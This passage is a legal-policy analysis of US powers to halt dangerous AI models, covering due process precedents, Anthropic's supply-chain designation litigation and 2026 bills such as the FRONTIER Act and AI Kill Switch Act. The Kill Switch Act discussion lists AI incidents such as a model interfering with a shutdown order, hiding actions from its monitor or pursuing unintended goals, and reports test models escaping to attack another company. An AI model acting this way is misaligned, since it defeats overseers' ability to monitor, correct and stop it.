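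The model itself has no rights or standing under US law. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI. The result is the same elsewhere, because no legislature has granted models the right to sue. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued the Navy over its sonar in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The Ninth Circuit thought the Constitution might let Congress authorise such a suit, but found that Congress had not done so. A court would probably dismiss a suit brought in the name of Mythos for the same reason.

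Some federal cases name property as the defendant, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006). These are civil forfeiture suits, in which the government claims property because of its connection to a violation of law. If somebody tried to export the test-case weights illegally, prosecutors might bring such a suit against the disks that held them. The company could contest the claim as owner. Under the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, the government must normally prove its case and return property to an innocent owner. But the Act excludes forfeitures under some export and sanctions laws, so the company might have less protection in the cases most likely to involve model weights.

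### How much process is due

The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials read his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. They let him reply in writing, but he wanted an oral hearing before the payments stopped. The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
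- the risk that the procedure will lead to a mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

A company claiming due process must first show that it has liberty or property at stake. Mark and Scher call due process concerns about AI licensing "negligible", though they advise regulators to define a laboratory's entitlement to develop models and when it begins. That advice suits a licence, which the government grants and can define. It is less useful for an order against an existing model, because the developer already owns the weights under ordinary property and trade secret law.

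Officials have a better argument if they restrict only exports. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. An order that also prevents release at home restricts more than foreign trade.

### Ninety minutes or fourteen days

Suppose officials learn that the company in variant B is about to release its model, and give it 90 minutes to cancel. Anthropic says it received an ultimatum of that length in June.

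The company has a lot at stake, but a short delay would do limited damage. At the $200 million monthly profit assumed in the seizure example, each day of delay would cost it about $7 million. The risk of a mistake is high. Both sides' tests show that the model can build attacks, but the two sides may disagree about whether its safeguards block such requests, whether rival models can already build the same attacks, and whether a narrower restriction would work. Nobody can settle those questions in 90 minutes.

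The government's interest depends on the kind of release. If the company plans to publish the weights, wrongly allowing it cannot be undone, and courts have long let officials act before a hearing in such emergencies. *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) allowed a city to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A 90-minute order to hold back the weights would probably be lawful if the company got a hearing within days.

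A paid service is less urgent because the company could withdraw it the next day. Officials would also have trouble justifying the deadline if they had known the launch date for a month.

If officials gave 14 days' notice, summarised their unclassified evidence and invited a written reply, the company and the government testers could run the same prompts on the safeguarded version and compare the results. That might resolve the main dispute in an afternoon. The procedure would be little extra work for officials, but notice of a ban would give the company a reason to publish the model during the two weeks. Officials could prevent this with a temporary hold that ended automatically unless they issued a reasoned decision.

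On the same assumption about profit, a 14-day hold would cost the company about $93 million, compared with $1.2 billion for a mistaken six-month ban. The notice, evidence and written reply would very likely satisfy *Mathews* even without an oral hearing, since Eldridge did not get one either.

### Ralls v. CFIUS

Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. Both owners were executives at the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls planned to install. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training.

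Ralls completed the purchase before reporting it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risks. CFIUS told Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites. In September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, the first such presidential order in 22 years. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence, so the company could not tell whether the problem was its owners, the turbines or the location.

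The foreign investment statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action and findings, and a district judge dismissed the due process claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reinstated the claim in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson reasoned that a court could decide whether the procedure had been fair without deciding whether the wind farms were a threat. The statute barred review of the president's judgement about the threat but did not clearly bar review of the procedure, and courts need very clear evidence before they conclude that Congress meant to bar a constitutional claim.

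The government also argued that Ralls had given up any protection by completing the purchase without seeking approval first. The court disagreed, because Ralls had owned the projects under state law since the purchase and the statute did not require prior approval. It held that Ralls had a right to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but no right to see classified evidence.

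The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back. Officials could have disclosed the unclassified evidence, read the company's reply and reached the same decision, and no court could then have reviewed it. The two sides settled in 2015.

A developer in variant B could make the same claim but might not learn much, because officials could classify the most important evidence, the government's test report. The developer would have one advantage over Ralls, in that it could test the model again and put its own results on the record.

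### Limits on court review

Most legal challenges to federal agency decisions rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful, or that are arbitrary because officials ignored important facts or gave no sensible explanation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from these provisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A developer therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export control letter merely because it is poorly reasoned.

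The export regulations give a company 45 days to appeal a restriction to the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS. He may hold an informal hearing but does not have to, and the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. The June letter came without warning, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Appealing it would have been awkward because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it himself, and Anthropic would have been asking Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to overrule his superior.

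*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limits review of security clearance decisions. Thomas Egan lost a labourer's job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the merits of that refusal, because nobody has a right to a clearance and predicting whom to trust with secrets is a task for the executive. Government lawyers often cite *Egan* for broad deference on national security. The case would protect a decision to deny the test-case company's engineers access to a classified report, but it does not show that officials have power over software the company wrote itself.

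The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department must claim it personally, and a judge decides whether the claim is valid. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in an Air Force bomber crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

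The state secrets privilege keeps evidence out of court, and sometimes prevents a court from deciding a claim at all. After the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the manufacturers argued that the Navy had withheld essential information from them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide that claim without exposing secrets, and left each side with the money it already had. The same could happen to a developer whose case depended on the government's classified tests.

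Judges can also read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. Statutes allow this in reviews of sanctions and of supply-chain exclusions. This is better for the developer than leaving the evidence out, but its lawyers cannot correct a technical mistake they never see. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that officials should reduce this problem where they can, by giving the other side an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material. In the TikTok case of 2025, the Supreme Court did not consider the government's secret evidence, and Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that in a separate opinion.

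Two kinds of claim usually survive these limits:

- **Constitutional claims.** In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the CIA's decision to dismiss an employee was beyond APA review, but that he could still claim that it violated the Constitution. A developer could likewise bring free speech and due process claims against an export order, and a takings claim if it wants compensation.
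- **Claims that officials acted beyond their authority.** The Supreme Court confined these in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition. It called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

The second kind of claim would be hard to win against an order like the one in June. Misreading the phrase "specific exports" in the export regulations might count as an ordinary legal error, which is not enough. The developer would do better to argue that officials skipped the process that section 4817 requires before they impose controls on emerging technology. The officials could reply that they had a second legal ground that does not require that process.

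### Two designations of Anthropic

The main court test of executive discretion against an AI developer arose from a dispute over government purchasing. From autumn 2025, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let the models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

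*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service summary by Harris and Cho, says the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in a California district court, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit.

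### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the bans in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, in which it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the same restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years, during which the department praised the model and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

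Lin decided the due process claim under *Mathews*. A damaging official label deprives a company of liberty if the company also loses a legal right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The risk of a mistake was serious because the memorandum was wrong about the technology. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot access or change a model after the department installs it, and the department tests each new version before installing it. Anthropic could readily have explained this if officials had asked.

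The government argued that Anthropic could contest the designation afterwards. Lin answered that the government had shown no urgency that would justify designating the company first. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since officials later filed the entire record in public. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, which held that the department should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

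Lin also found that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had disagreed with the department openly. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. The regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote this one, a business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

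The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, holding that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her ruling permanently blocks the designation and the wider bans but leaves the department free to buy from other suppliers.

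Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, filed a brief for the government in the other case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify making military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic even in business unrelated to the military.

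### The D.C. Circuit's contrary result

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. In April, Judges Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital technology during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

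On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it said the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company respond. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority excused the lack of earlier process because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. On free speech, it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing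 an essential contract term, not for its public statements.

Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

The difference between the statutes explains part of the split. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and the majority had a reasonable textual argument that a supplier can manipulate a product without malice. But the majority's reading has few obvious limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk.

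The wording of the statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about the officials' motives. Retaliation was easier for Lin to see because she was looking at the two social media announcements and the bans on agencies and contractors as well as a designation. Her reasoning on due process is more convincing. The department allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and kept negotiating with Anthropic. Giving the company a few days to reply in writing would hardly have delayed the removal, even with a war about to begin.

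### Where the litigation stands

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 order as still in force. Harris and Cho also conclude that the department may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. The section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was pending in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it since.

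Losing the department's business matters less to Anthropic than losing the business of everyone who works with the military. Harris and Cho note that Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Both courts examined decisions that arose from government purchasing. In variant B, the government would be restricting what the company may offer to everyone else, so it could not rely on a customer's freedom to choose a supplier. But the company would have fewer ways to challenge an export order. Anthropic could use the APA in California and a special review statute in Washington, while Congress has provided neither for most export controls.

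### Procedure under each federal power

The table below covers orders against a developer or its model. Where it shows no compensation, the statute provides none, though the developer might still bring a takings claim.

| Power | Notice | Reasons | Time limit | Hearing | Court review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Marking on the document | Category of information | Usually 10 years, up to 25 | Holders can challenge; appeals panel | Mainly through FOIA suits | None |
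| Restricted Data produced privately | Published notice of the decision | Notice may omit details | None | In court, if officials seek an injunction | In an injunction case or prosecution | No general provision |
| Patent secrecy order | On issue | Little detail required | One year, renewable | Written appeal to Commerce | Mainly compensation suits | Yes, for proven loss |
| Export control letter | The letter, effective at once | Brief; no duty to disclose evidence | None for the control; licence decisions normally within 90 days | Appeal to BIS; hearing optional | No APA review; constitutional and beyond-authority claims | None |
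| Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 | By arrangement with the developer | None required | Up to 30 days of government access | None | Order creates no enforceable rights; coercion claims possible | None |
| Defense Production Act priority order | The order itself | Priority rating and legal authority | Delivery date in the order | Written request for an exception, then appeal | Possible, with deference to officials | Contract price |
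| Emergency economic order | Often none beforehand | Declared emergency; grounds may be classified | Emergency needs yearly renewal | Written request to the agency | APA and constitutional claims; judge may read secret evidence alone | None |
| Seizure without a statute | None set | None set | None set | None set | Court can order return | Constitutional claim only |
| Supply-chain exclusion under section 4713 | 30 days to respond, or afterwards if urgent | Yes, as far as security allows | No fixed end; yearly review | Written response | D.C. Circuit; judges may read secret evidence alone | None |

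## Bills that would create a power to stop a model

No current federal statute expressly lets an official stop a dangerous AI model. Two House bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop using or supplying one. Two other bills would require federal tests before release. None had become law by early December, and all four will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

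### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). Much of it would turn state rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits into federal ones. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue.

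The bill uses the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as California's SB 53, but it also covers a model that gives people help with a cyber weapon beyond what they could get from public sources. It would therefore cover the test-case model even if human hackers launched the attacks. It is doubtful that the state laws would cover the model in that case.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not near. A model that could help someone attack power stations next year arguably presents that risk today. Courts usually follow a statute's own definition, though a judge might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

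The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk leaves no time for this. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that sets out the facts and main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the company meets them or the risk has passed.

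An order can be narrow, for example by barring certain users or allowing internal use only with specified security measures. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on the original model's outputs. This would matter to a developer that uses a secret model to generate training data, as Anthropic's staff did with Model 2.

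The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary also decides whether the evidence is adequate, though another official may conduct the hearing.

Section 8's main weakness is that a court can review the facts only after a final order. Before then, the company can claim only that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A free speech claim against one particular order might not qualify, though courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 delay about two weeks. A provisional order that short could end before any judge considered the evidence for it, and no judge would ever consider it if no final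 order followed.

After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can get up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other action taken for that reason. Officials could no longer rely on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act for this purpose, and a company might even be able to challenge an informal request if it delayed a release. But the rule would apply only if the government acted because of a catastrophic risk. In a June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick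 cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence. A company challenging a similar letter would have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give an emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill would first require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and if the company offers the technology to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous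 year.

The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident has occurred". There are four kinds:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
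- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during structured testing do not count, so the order power does not cover a model that has caused no incident outside such testing, however dangerous it is. But the threshold for an incident can be low, because only the second kind requires harm. A coding agent hiding one action from its monitor during ordinary work would count.

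The sponsors describe a broader power. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the attack on Hugging Face and the June order against Anthropic. But Anthropic's case involved a jailbreak that testers had found, and the government cited no incident of the kinds listed in the bill. It is less clear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face attack, which began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Officials could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs when they broke into another company. That is a good argument, but a bill that its sponsors present as an answer to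 the attack should not need it. The text dates from 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, so it would reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. However, the bill sets no end date for an order. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations cost up to $2 million a day.

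### Bills that require testing first

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would require anyone deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Publishing the weights would count as deployment. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

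The bill resembles a licensing system because the developer would have to deal with the government before release. But it would ban deployment only if the developer had not cooperated, and it does not set test results that a model must achieve. A developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could apparently still release the model. The department would have to recommend to Congress whether to add standards or licences.

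A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could get another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would require the kind of review that Executive Order 14409 describes as voluntary.

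### Prospects in Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House does not appear to have voted on it. The main dispute is over state law. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the statutes the bill is meant to displace. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Section 8 of the bill could also change.

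The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Hawley's bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.

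### The case for a stopping power

The best argument for a new statute is that officials have already stopped models without one. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. An express power would require officials to state the danger that justifies their order and would give the company a procedure to follow. It would also settle whether Congress had authorised the order. Otherwise, the company's best legal challenge would be that Congress had not.

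Supporters also doubt that companies will stop themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. A developer that believes this still has to consider its investors and competitors. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a group that wants mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

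The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The Center would require public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override an order. These safeguards would apply whichever legal authority officials used, so the government could not avoid them by using export law instead.

The FRONTIER Act meets these demands only in part. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, and court review comes late. Congress gets notice but no special power to cancel an order. Such a power would be hard to write, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot undo an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. A bill to cancel an order would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress could instead make every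 order expire after a few months unless Congress voted to extend it.

### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that the officials who would use this power have already punished an AI company unlawfully, as Judge Rita Lin found in the supply-chain case. The Center for American Progress's worry about favouritism also applies, because section 8 doesn't expressly require the Secretary to treat equally dangerous models alike. Supporters can reply that officials can already favour companies under fewer rules, and that a court could strike down a final order as arbitrary if the Secretary singled out one developer without good reason. This reply is convincing for final orders but not for the first 45 days. Letting a judge hear the case within a week or two would remove most of that difference.

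A second worry is that stopping a model also takes it away from defenders. The security expert Katie Moussouris made this complaint about the June order, and it would apply to a waterworks using the test-case model to find its own flaws. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would allow a partial order, which could stop a public release but let waterworks keep their access. An official acting in a hurry might still choose a complete ban. Hackers could also target a shutdown mechanism, and one who gained control of it could cut off hospitals or banks that depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the officials who write its rules to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

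Neither bill can do much about weights that are already public. Lieu accepted that his bill would not affect open-weight models, because people can download and change them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act could prevent an American company from publishing its weights, but an order after publication would not bind people who had already downloaded them. A critic could therefore argue that the bills would burden American companies while Chinese open models kept improving. Lieu answers that closed models are already breaking into other companies. That is a good reason to regulate them first, but the benefit of stopping a closed model shrinks as open models catch up.

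Developers might also become less candid. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months, and every frontier developer would have to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours. If those reports could lead to a shutdown, a company would have reason to test less or to write vaguely. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring an independent verifier, a licensed outside body with access to unredacted records that must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one. The government would depend heavily on what smaller developers chose to report. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a company that promptly reports a danger try to fix it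 before any order takes effect, except in an emergency.

Foreign customers may object as well. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". A bill with that name makes the diplomats' job harder. Supporters could answer that foreign governments have more reason to worry about a power with no published rules than about one with them.

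### Variants B and C, day by day

This example assumes that the test-case company meets both bills' size thresholds. In variant B, the company plans to release the model on Friday, and the Commerce Secretary learns of the plan on Wednesday. Before issuing an order against the release under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could give the company a day to respond, or explain in writing why even a day was too long. In variant C, where the company uses the model only internally, the Secretary could issue the same kind of order against that use.

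The AI Kill Switch Act would not let the government stop the model in either variant, because no incident has happened. The table counts from the day the company receives an order and assumes that the company and the officials use all the time they have. For the AI Kill Switch Act, it also assumes that an incident has already happened.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect; company can go to the D.C. Circuit |
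| 2 | | Last day to ask for reconsideration |
| 3 | Congressional committees have a copy | |
| 7 | | Decision due; silence means refusal |
| 10 | Last day to ask for a hearing | |
| 40 | Decision due after the hearing | |
| 45 | Order lapses or a final order replaces it; company can then sue | |
| 60 | | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit |
| 135 | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order continues until the Secretary or a court ends it |

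Under the FRONTIER Act, the company in variant B could shorten this timetable by making the model safer. If the order listed removal of the hacking ability as the remedy and the company finished that work on day 20, it could apply for rescission at once and would get an answer by day 34. Defying the order would be a poor choice, because the maximum fine of $10 million a day is more than the profit of about $7 million a day assumed in the seizure example.

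In variant C, the staff would have to stop using the model by the deadline in the order, but the company would keep the weights. Section 8 lets officials restrict what a company does with a model, but not take a copy of it. Hawley's bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights. Section 8 also seems not to apply to a model that is only being stored. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, but the Secretary can restrict only development, deployment and internal use.

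Suppose instead that the AI Kill Switch Act is in force and the company in variant B offers the model as a paid service. Twenty days after launch, the model hides an action from its monitor. The company must report this within 15 days of discovering it, but the Secretary could order a shutdown sooner if officials learned of it another way. If the company had published the weights, it could shut down its own copy but not copies held by others.

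If the model in variant C did the same thing while writing code for the staff, it would be an incident in ordinary work but not in a structured test. The text also supports two readings of whether the bill covers the secret model at all. The company could argue that the bill covers only technology it offers to others. Officials would reply that the definition of covered technology mentions only computing costs, so a company covered because of its public products is covered for its secret model too.

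### Who may know, and other gaps

Neither bill settles who may know that an order exists. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders or forbid the company to reveal one. Published final orders may be redacted to protect trade secrets or national security, and the redactions could perhaps cover the model's name. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify the model's users where practicable, but in variant C the users are the company's own staff, so outsiders would learn nothing. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

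A water company could therefore go 45 days without learning that the government had judged a model able to attack its pumps. The committees would know, but the bill does not specify whether they may warn anyone. An employee who wanted to reveal the order would have to rely on existing whistleblower laws. A publicly listed developer would have to decide what to tell investors about a flagship product it could no longer use.

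The FRONTIER Act entitles the company to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified information. Read literally, this gives the company more than *Ralls* did, but officials would surely resist showing a classified test report to engineers without clearances. If they protected the report by not relying on it, they might not have enough evidence to support the order. Neither bill mentions compensation, so a company that could not use its model for six months because of an order would have to bring a takings claim, and the gold mine case would be a precedent against it.
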